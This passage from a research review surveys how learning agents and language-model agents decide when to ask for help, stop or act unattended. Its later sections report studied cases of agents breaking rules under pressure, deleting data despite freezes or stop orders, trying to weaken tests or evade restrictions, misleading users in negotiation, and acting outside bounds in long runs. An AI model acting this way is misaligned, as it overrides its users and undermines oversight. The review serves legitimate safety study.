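With c = 99 and k = 0.5, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.5%. If the mentor answers only one question in ten and the agent otherwise has to guess, the expected benefit of asking falls to a tenth and the threshold rises to 5%. An agent with an unreliable mentor should therefore ask less often, and it will make more mistakes on its own.

Knowing p is the hard part, because an agent in a new situation may be confidently wrong. Most methods instead have the agent ask for help when plausible policies disagree about what to do, or when the situation is unlike those it has met before.

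### Asking when plausible policies disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that uses disagreement. It learns while it works, in a world that never resets, so it can't practise first and discard its mistakes. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps a list of policies the mentor might be using, each with a weight. Whenever the mentor acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
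2. It ranks the policies by weight and selects the leading ones. A policy qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading policy gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it lets the mentor choose.

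Suppose one of the two leading policies turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, while the other turns left 40% and right 60%. The imitator turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If both policies turned left half the time, it would never ask. It asks because the policies disagree, so randomness in the mentor's behaviour alone doesn't trigger a request.

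Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the pattern of recommendations clearly stops matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Most steps required no recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

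The mathematical guarantee limits how often the imitator asks over an unlimited run. If θₜ is its probability of asking at step t, then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight that the imitator initially gave to the mentor's true policy. The right side is finite, so θₜ has to shrink towards 0. The imitator may still ask infinitely many times, but the inequality implies that the expected number of questions in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

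This bound constrains the imitator only in the very long run. In the restaurant example α was 10⁻¹⁴, and if all policies started with equal weight, the right side of the inequality is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The inequality would rule out asking at every step only after about that many steps. The bound therefore explains little of the imitator's good results in the simulation.

A small α makes the imitator ask for help more often, but also makes it safer. The mentor's true policy stays among the leading ones throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the example, the chance that it drops out is at most about one in 190 million. As long as it stays, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would, because it always uses the lowest estimate among the leading policies. It therefore never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

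Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because if the event becomes a thousand times rarer under the mentor, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator falls by far less than a factor of a thousand.

The proofs assume that the mentor's true policy is on the initial list, which the researchers concede is unrealistic in many settings. If it is missing, the leading policies might all choose the same wrong action, and the imitator would take it without asking.

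### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use distance from earlier situations as the warning sign. Their agent tries to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Its chance of doing so over a whole run is the product of its chances at each step. If that chance is 99.9% at each step, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. It never observes these probabilities and learns only from a mentor's answers.

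To apply an answer in more than one situation, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, π is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. The mentor's advice for a similar situation s′ is therefore almost as safe to follow in s as the advice for s. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually also suit a 3.1 mm spot.

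Even with this assumption, an agent that asks questions less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 100,000 sections and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps. It has no information about at least 90% of the sections, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. With L = 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, but about 450,000 wrong guesses bring the total chance of catastrophe to roughly two in three, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

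The agent can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn from examples. The algorithm learns from the mentor's answers to occasional random questions and proposes an action at each step. Before taking that action, the agent looks for the most similar situation in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks again. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the damage from each one. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks both approach 0.

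*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without a mentor, the agent can't tell which is which until it has made a choice it can't undo. With a mentor and the same kinds of assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though the agent starts with no knowledge and can never reset. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent may inherit the mentor's faults.

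An agent's requests for help become less frequent only slowly when situations have many relevant features. In the version for avoiding catastrophe, the number of requests grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent would ask for help at 3% of steps in a million-step run if n is 1, and at 53% if n is 10.

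### What an unanswered question costs

All these guarantees assume that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act. If nobody answers, the agent has no guidance at the steps it judged most doubtful.

The imitator that uses disagreement may then have no action left to take. If one leading policy always turns left and the other always turns right, the lowest probability for each direction is 0, so the imitator always lets the mentor choose. The algorithm has no rule for what to do if the mentor isn't there. An agent facing the choice between permanently high and permanently low reward would have to guess, and half the time it would be stuck with the low reward.

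An agent may still face a serious risk when its mentor replies most of the time. Suppose the agent needs 487 answers, as the restaurant imitator did, and each question has a 90% chance of a reply. It will have to ask about 541 questions, and about 54 will go unanswered. If it guesses on each of those, with a 1% risk of disaster per guess, the chance of at least one disaster is about 42%. The negative result in the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues is also relevant when replies are rare, because the agent learns nothing from an unanswered question. If the number of replies grows too slowly, asking often can't make up for it.

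The harm from a late reply depends on what happens while the agent waits. A program that pauses for approval before deleting a file loses only time. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres while waiting two seconds for an answer, so the answer is about a situation the car has already left. Under local generalisation, following it adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. That bound may be small on a straight road and large at a junction. The car can still use the answer as a training example, much as DAgger would, but the answer comes too late to prevent a mistake the car has already made.

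### Asking after the mistake

An agent that asks for help too late gets little protection, even if its mentor always answers. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the timing of requests in CoinRun, the game in which an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learns to run there and ignore the coin. The researchers moved the coin and let the agent consult a mentor, another program that had trained with the coin in varying places. The mentor chose the agent's action for one step at a time. The researchers compared methods at the same frequency of asking, each on 1,000 levels, rather than penalising requests.

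The agent first decided when to ask for help using five measures of how undecided it was. For example, it asked when the probability it gave to its most likely action fell below a threshold based on its behaviour in training. With each measure, the agent scored higher than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. No measure was significantly better than the others.

The agent seldom asked for help when it reached the coin in the middle of the level. It asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin and found nothing at the end. A late request can still help in a game where the agent can turn back, but not where the first mistake is permanent. Asking at random times worked significantly better than using any of the five measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor can step in before the agent goes wrong.

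The agent had learned to keep running, so it was not undecided at the coin. Trinh and colleagues therefore also tried a detector of unfamiliar observations. The detector barely improved on the first five measures when applied to the raw image, where the coin takes up only a few pixels. When applied to the agent's internal representation of the scene, it did about as well as asking at random, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

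To see how much the timing of requests could improve, the researchers trained two more networks on the test levels themselves to choose between the agent and the mentor at each step. Such training is impossible when the new conditions are unknown, but it gives a standard for comparison. Both networks did far better than the other methods, and better than the mentor alone. The network given the image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal representation asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second network tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

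Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, which had never mattered in training. They didn't check the representation directly, but their explanation fits the earlier finding that such agents score about the same when the coin is invisible. Guarantees based on similarity also depend on how a situation is described. If the description omits the coin, a level with a coin ahead and one without look identical, even though the mentor would act differently in them. Local generalisation can then fail, and the agent has no reason to ask for help.

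Disagreement between policies could work better here as a signal to ask for help. "Run to the end" and "fetch the coin" both fit the training levels, but they lead to different actions when the coin is in the middle of a level, so an agent that still considered both would ask at the right moment. However, the agent would need to have retained "fetch the coin" throughout training, when the difference between the two policies never mattered.

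*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) broadened the test to 19 simulated environments, including grid worlds, video games and a robot task. A novice first masters its training tasks alone, then faces unfamiliar tasks with a simulated expert available. It must decide when to hand over control and when to take it back. This reverses the sphere game, where the agent trains with an expert and then loses it.

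Since the novice can't practise with the expert, Danesh and colleagues let it rehearse with substitutes. They train a weaker novice on only a few tasks, and the real novice acts as its expert on the full set. They then pick the rule for asking for help that works best in this rehearsal. They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, and no method was consistently the best. A substantial gap remained between these rules and the best possible ones, which they attribute to the simplicity of the rules they considered rather than to the rehearsal. The expert in these experiments always responded when the novice handed over control, so the results don't show how a novice would cope if no expert answered.

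### Asking when nothing is unknown

An agent can also learn to ask as a routine. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt with ten example conversations. In each one, a user asked a computer to evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the two unknown values before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to answer once the computer knew all the values.

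The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked the right number of questions, so it had not simply learned to ask twice. With no unknowns, it still tended to ask a question before answering. For example, given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8.

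All ten examples in Gopher's prompt fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least once before answering", and Gopher's behaviour matched the second rule. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation without reinforcement learning, since Gopher picked up the habit from its prompt while its weights stayed fixed. Adding examples with no unknowns would correct this habit, but not necessarily others.

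The question did little harm because someone was there to answer it. With nobody there, an agent with the same habit might have waited indefinitely for a number it already had. A request for help is therefore poor evidence that an agent needs help, or that it can tell when it does. A test of whether an agent asks for the right reasons has to include tasks where information is missing and tasks where it is not.

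### Stopping as the fallback

An agent that can't count on a reply may be able to stop instead. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study how a policy trained from recordings can do this when its actions have different effects in a new environment. The learner gets complete recordings of the expert in the training environment, but its recordings from the new environment show only where the expert went, not which actions it took. Dashcam videos from another city, for instance, show the road but not the steering commands.

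The SeqRejectron algorithm first finds all the policies that match every action in the training recordings. It chooses one to act and a small group of others, called validators, to check it. The chosen policy runs until a validator would take a different action, then stops. For example, two driving policies might both match everything the expert did on dry roads, but on ice one might brake before a bend while the other keeps its speed. The car would stop there because the recordings don't show which policy is right.

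The validators need to raise the alarm before the acting policy departs from the expert. Nobody knows which of the matching policies is the expert's, so the algorithm looks for a group of validators that protects against all of them. A small group is enough because of a symmetry. If someone draws 20 policies independently in the same way and makes 19 of them validators, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the remaining policy disagrees before any validator does. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into protection against every matching policy, on average over the recorded routes in the new environment.

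They prove that, if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the policy rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it does little worse than the expert until it stops. Both bounds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n when there are n recordings of each kind, so halving them takes about four times as many recordings. As in Foster and colleagues' theory of cloning, longer tasks don't in themselves require more recordings. The basic version requires the expert's policy to be among those the learner considers, but the guarantees weaken only gradually if it is merely close to one of them.

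The guarantee doesn't count unfinished work as a loss. If a delivery robot in a new building stops halfway through 40 of its 100 deliveries, the calculation includes only what happened before each stop. A robot that always stopped at the first step would have no excess loss. Goel and colleagues can limit how often the policy stops in a new environment only if that environment is similar enough to the old one. The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, which won't exist if the expert has never been there.

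In a second version of the guarantee, the expert takes over when the policy stops, and the calculation includes everything that happens afterwards, so the policy can't do well by stopping just after it has put the car in a hopeless position. This version also assumes that someone is ready to take over.

Without such a person, the harm done by stopping itself has to enter the calculation. If a wrong action loses c and stopping loses d, the chance of being right that justifies acting falls from c/(1 + c) to

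(c − d) / (1 + c)

When c = 99, a car caught in a blizzard should drive on from a lay-by only if it is more than 99% sure of its next action, because stopping there does no harm (d = 0). In the fast lane of a motorway, where other cars may hit it if it stops, d might be 50. The car should then keep driving if it is more than 49% sure, at least until it reaches somewhere safer.

SeqRejectron stops at the first disagreement, wherever the car is. Goel and colleagues say a selective policy would safely pull over in a blizzard, but pulling over requires braking and steering on ice, which a car trained on dry roads may not have learned. Designers would have to teach it that manoeuvre separately and have it check for disagreement before it leaves the last lay-by.

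## Language-model agents working unattended

A language-model agent has an advantage over the agents described so far, because it can still read its instructions after the person who wrote them has left. It is a model, trained on large amounts of text, that a program runs in a loop. At each turn the model reads its context, a running text of the user's request, the documents it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. It then writes its next action, such as a command to run or a change to a file.

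People guide these agents by giving instructions, answering questions, approving or refusing proposed actions, and correcting mistakes. When an agent works unattended, it has only the original instructions and any rules in the files it reads.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests what human input an unattended agent has to do without. The company analysed why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops during sessions with a user, and why users interrupt it. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude itself sorted the cases into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

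Following an instruction is a different task from referring a new decision to a person. Suppose a user tells an agent to free up disk space without touching the invoices, then leaves for the night. The agent follows the instruction if it leaves the invoices alone when nobody is watching. If it then discovers that invoices take up most of the disk, it faces a decision the user didn't foresee, and it should wait for the user to decide in the morning. Following the instruction is like recall in the sphere game. To refer the decision, which is like consulting a mentor, the agent first has to notice that its instructions don't cover the case.

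*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes several kinds of request that an agent should refer back. A request may be ambiguous; "clean up my Gmail", for example, could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. It may also contain contradictory constraints, or call for an irreversible action with serious consequences.

Agents have failed even to follow explicit instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit freeze. In another, an agent kept deleting emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, so a user's presence doesn't guarantee control.

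### When a rule blocks the task

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents tasks that they could finish only by breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, but deleting everything it was allowed to wasn't enough, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. The other tasks involved releasing software without a manager's approval and sending a partner a customer list that a privacy policy didn't fully allow the agent to share. In each case the agent could stop, report the problem and leave the protected material alone.

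The researchers ran each of four models 48 times in six conditions. Two conditions had no user. In one of these, the software told the agent to see the task through, and repeated the message up to six times if the agent tried to stop. The other four conditions kept these instructions and added a scripted user, who sent a message whenever the agent completed a step or tried to stop. The silent user's message said only that there was no response. The assenting user told the agent to continue, the delegating user said they trusted it, and the questioning user asked whether it was confident in what it had just done, and why.

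The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule.

| Condition | Three open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added pressure | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, pressure to finish | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user, pressure to finish | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user, pressure to finish | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user, pressure to finish | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user, pressure to finish | 41.7% | 2.1% |

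The pressure to finish had a large effect when nobody was present. The effect of having a user is harder to isolate, because every condition with a user also held the agent's first change to a file or database for sign-off. This step didn't prevent violations, but it may have made the agent more careful, which could help explain why violations fell from 68.8% to 47.2% when the only "user" was a message saying that nobody had responded.

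The comparison between the delegating and questioning users is cleaner, since both conditions had the sign-off step and a user who replied. In the open-weight models, expressed trust led to far more violations than questions did. Lee and colleagues conclude more broadly that violations stay high whenever the user doesn't question the agent, whether the user is silent, assenting or delegating. However, most of the difference between questioning and not questioning comes from the delegating user. The violation counts for the silent and questioning users differed by only eight runs out of 144, which could easily be chance.

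The user who asked the question gave the agent no information about the task. In the sphere game, an expert helps by revealing an order the agent can't see. Here, the rule was already written in the agent's working environment, and the question seems to have helped the agent act on it.

Something other than a person might prompt an agent in the same way a questioning user does. Lee and colleagues told agents working alone to keep notes on their actions and the basis for each decision. Across three of the models, the violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% under a questioning user. GPT-5.6 Luna did as well with notes as with the user, while gpt-oss-20b wrote notes in all 48 runs and broke the rules as often as without them.

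### A way to hand the task back

An agent may also behave better if it has an accepted way to give up. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took software bugs that agents could normally fix and introduced faults into the working environment. Some faults cleared after a retry, while others, such as source files the agent had no permission to change, needed outside help. Eight models attempted each task in at most 80 steps, both with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person.

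Agents without the tool usually had enough evidence of a lasting fault after seven or eight steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps. Agents with the tool made an average of 17.5 further calls, and 6.7% of their runs reached the limit. The tool also reduced the share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after it had the evidence, such as trying to get round a restriction or weaken the tests, from 3.89% to 0.68%.

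No person answered these requests, because using the tool ended the run. The agents could also have stopped by submitting their work marked as unverified. The tool came with instructions to hand over problems that the agent couldn't resolve, so Chen and colleagues may mainly have shown the value of telling an agent that leaving a task unfinished is acceptable. This is encouraging for unattended work, since a designer can provide such a tool even if nobody will read the report until the next day.

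The benefit varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5, which had often run to the limit without the tool, used it in 82.0% of runs with lasting faults, while Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7%. The researchers then gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a program that watched for signs of a lasting fault and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. This time a script repaired the fault after a handover so the agent could continue, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

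Making it easier to stop also led to some unnecessary stops. In ten runs, agents handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. The handover reports, as judged by a language model, nearly always named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. Someone who arrives the next morning without having watched the run would have to reconstruct the missing details.

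### A user who leaves everything to the agent

In negotiation, having a user present can make an agent behave worse. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over things like the price of a used car. They tested eight models in seven games, with and without a user whom one of the agents could consult privately. Another language model played the user.

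Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They also misled or improperly pressured the other side more often, in 5.5% of games compared with 2.6%, and treated their own user similarly in 14.3% of games. Some presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed demand. For example, one agent told the other side that a figure was non-negotiable, although its user had described it as a strong target rather than a minimum. The user was available throughout, so the user's absence can't explain the agent's failure to follow the instruction.

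The researchers also tested a passive user, who answered every query with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain in earnings disappeared, so it must have depended on what the user told the agent. The bad behaviour became less common, but agents still misled or pressured the passive user in 8.6% of games and the other side in 3.7%. The figures for the other side are the fairer comparison, because an agent working alone has no user to mislead.

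Pan and colleagues don't fully isolate the effect of a user's presence either. Agents working without a user received the user's preferences in their initial instructions, whereas agents with a user had to ask for them. The two groups therefore differed in the information they started with as well as in whether they had someone to consult.

None of these experiments changes only whether a person is available. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* adds a sign-off step along with the user, *Knowing When to Stop* adds instructions along with the tool, and the negotiation experiment changes where the agent gets its information. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) has a related design, but it varies whether someone is watching rather than whether someone will answer. Some agents learn that human researchers are recording and evaluating their responses, and others learn that nobody is.

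A cleaner test would give every agent the same instructions, preferences, tools and sign-off step. The experimenter would tell half the agents that a person can answer questions and the other half that nobody can until the run is over. Within each half, only some questions would get an answer. This would separate the effect of expecting help from the effect of receiving it.

### Asking, and asking in time

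Agents also differ in how readily they ask an available person for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and interprets this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. It cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The data also come from interactive sessions in which half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so they provide little evidence of how the agent behaves when left alone for hours.

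*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left out part of what they wanted. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of all the questions, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. Gopher made a similar mistake when it asked about the value of 6.

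On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Much of their asking therefore followed from an instruction to ask. An agent given a general instruction to proceed with an overnight job may ask very little, even if it reaches a decision the user would have wanted to make.

Getting an answer from the user doesn't always help. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent had deferred to users who knew less about the website than it could have found out by checking.

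*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that information about the goal of a long task was useful mainly in the first 10% of the run, while missing details about the input could still help until about halfway through. But in 300 sessions where agents decided when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked. A user who plans to leave could therefore do much of the necessary supervision at the start, but only if the agent asks its questions while the user is still there.

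*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. The model became better at seeking help and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between software engineering and database queries. This is evidence of a fairly general skill, but one that relies on help being available. The mathematical guarantees for agents that ask for help also assume that someone answers before the agent acts.

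### Watching other models

An agent with no person to consult may still be able to watch other agents. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested this in a bandit task with 25 options. Ten copies of the same language model played for 100 rounds, each for its own reward. In each round, an agent could look at another agent's previous choice and payoff before choosing. Looking, thinking and choosing all drew on the same allowance of 4,096 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that ran out before choosing earned nothing in that round.

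The other agents' choices contained useful information, since a simple algorithm that decided when and whom to watch earned clearly more than a similar algorithm that learned alone. But none of the three language models clearly benefited from watching. Compared with agents working alone, total reward rose by 1.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4.0% for Ministral-3-14B, and fell by 20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Qwen's agents often spent so long deciding whether and whom to watch that they never made a choice. They made one in 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% when they worked alone. Their total reward was about the same, so they must have earned roughly 23% more per completed round. Watching improved their choices, but the missed rounds cancelled out the benefit.

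In 93.2% of comparable cases, the option a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found itself. The problem with these agents was instead that they soon settled on the same few options and stopped trying others. In a version with effectively unlimited options, all three models discovered fewer on their own when they could watch each other. As in Rogers' model, copying helped the individual but left fewer new discoveries to copy.

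Jha and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. They reserved half of each agent's tokens for making its choice, which raised the Qwen agents' round completion rate by 19.5 percentage points. Qwen and Ministral then did slightly better with others to watch than alone, but GPT-OSS still did worse. In a separate test, they blocked watching in 15% of cases and made the agent try a new option. GPT-OSS tried more options and Qwen earned more, but Qwen's agents still did slightly worse than agents working alone under the same rule. Ministral also improved, but it improved more when working alone.

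The agents in this study watched other models rather than people, and the researchers didn't remove those models partway through to see what each agent had retained. The results therefore cover only how agents use guidance while it is available. They still suggest that a group of unattended agents can't be relied on to make up for a missing expert, even when its members have found something worth copying.

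### Longer runs in practice

Developers' own reports come closer to real unattended work, but they lack controlled comparisons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into restrictions in their environment, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the area it was supposed to stay in.

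In one case, the user told the model to report its results only inside the company, but the task's public instructions asked for a public submission. The model published its results, evidently giving the public instructions priority over the user's. A more cautious agent would have kept the results internal and told the user about the conflict.

Several causes could have contributed to such behaviour. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped the new model stay within bounds for longer. The model's persistence also gave it more chances to find a weakness in its environment. Long runs also give small departures time to accumulate, as happened with the cloned coding agents. OpenAI didn't run the same tasks with a person at hand, so its account can't show how much the user's absence contributed.

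OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it with further training and a monitor that follows the whole run. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the run and alert the user. OpenAI reported no serious cases in the first several weeks after restoring access. But it had changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The monitor also ends the unattended period only if someone responds to the alert.

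### What carries over from the navigation agents

When guidance ends, language-model agents often carry on when they should stop, whereas the agents in Goal Cycle stopped exploring when no expert was present. The difference may come from what training rewarded. Goal Cycle agents were rewarded for waiting for an expert. Chen and colleagues point out that developers train coding agents to complete tasks, so an agent may learn to keep going even when it can't succeed.

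Both kinds of agent seem to fail to use evidence in a similar way. MEDAL-ADR received a penalty at almost every sphere the anti-expert led it to, but kept following it. Coding agents without the handover tool had enough evidence of a lasting fault in 98.6% of the relevant runs, but about a third still carried on until they ran out of steps. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found a related gap in question answering, where models could recognise an ambiguous question but rarely asked what it meant.

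Language models differ more from MEDAL-ADR in memory. MEDAL-ADR had to hold the order of the spheres in its network's activity and lost it when the episode ended, whereas a language model can reread an instruction word for word while it is still in its context. A language model has also learned from text what a legal hold or a manager's approval is for, so it doesn't need an expert to demonstrate that such things matter. This makes good behaviour without a person more plausible than in the sphere game, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished all 48 of its runs without a violation when nobody was present and there was no added pressure. The same model broke a rule in 13 of 48 runs when the software repeatedly prompted it to finish, so knowing the rules did not always prevent violations under pressure.

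A language-model agent could train for unattended work through a form of expert dropout, practising with a user who is only sometimes available, much as MEDAL-ADR practised with an expert who kept disappearing. If the reward counted only finished tasks, the agent would learn to finish them by breaking rules whenever the user was away. The reward would also need to credit the agent for asking when someone can answer, and for leaving the decision open and reporting it clearly when nobody can.
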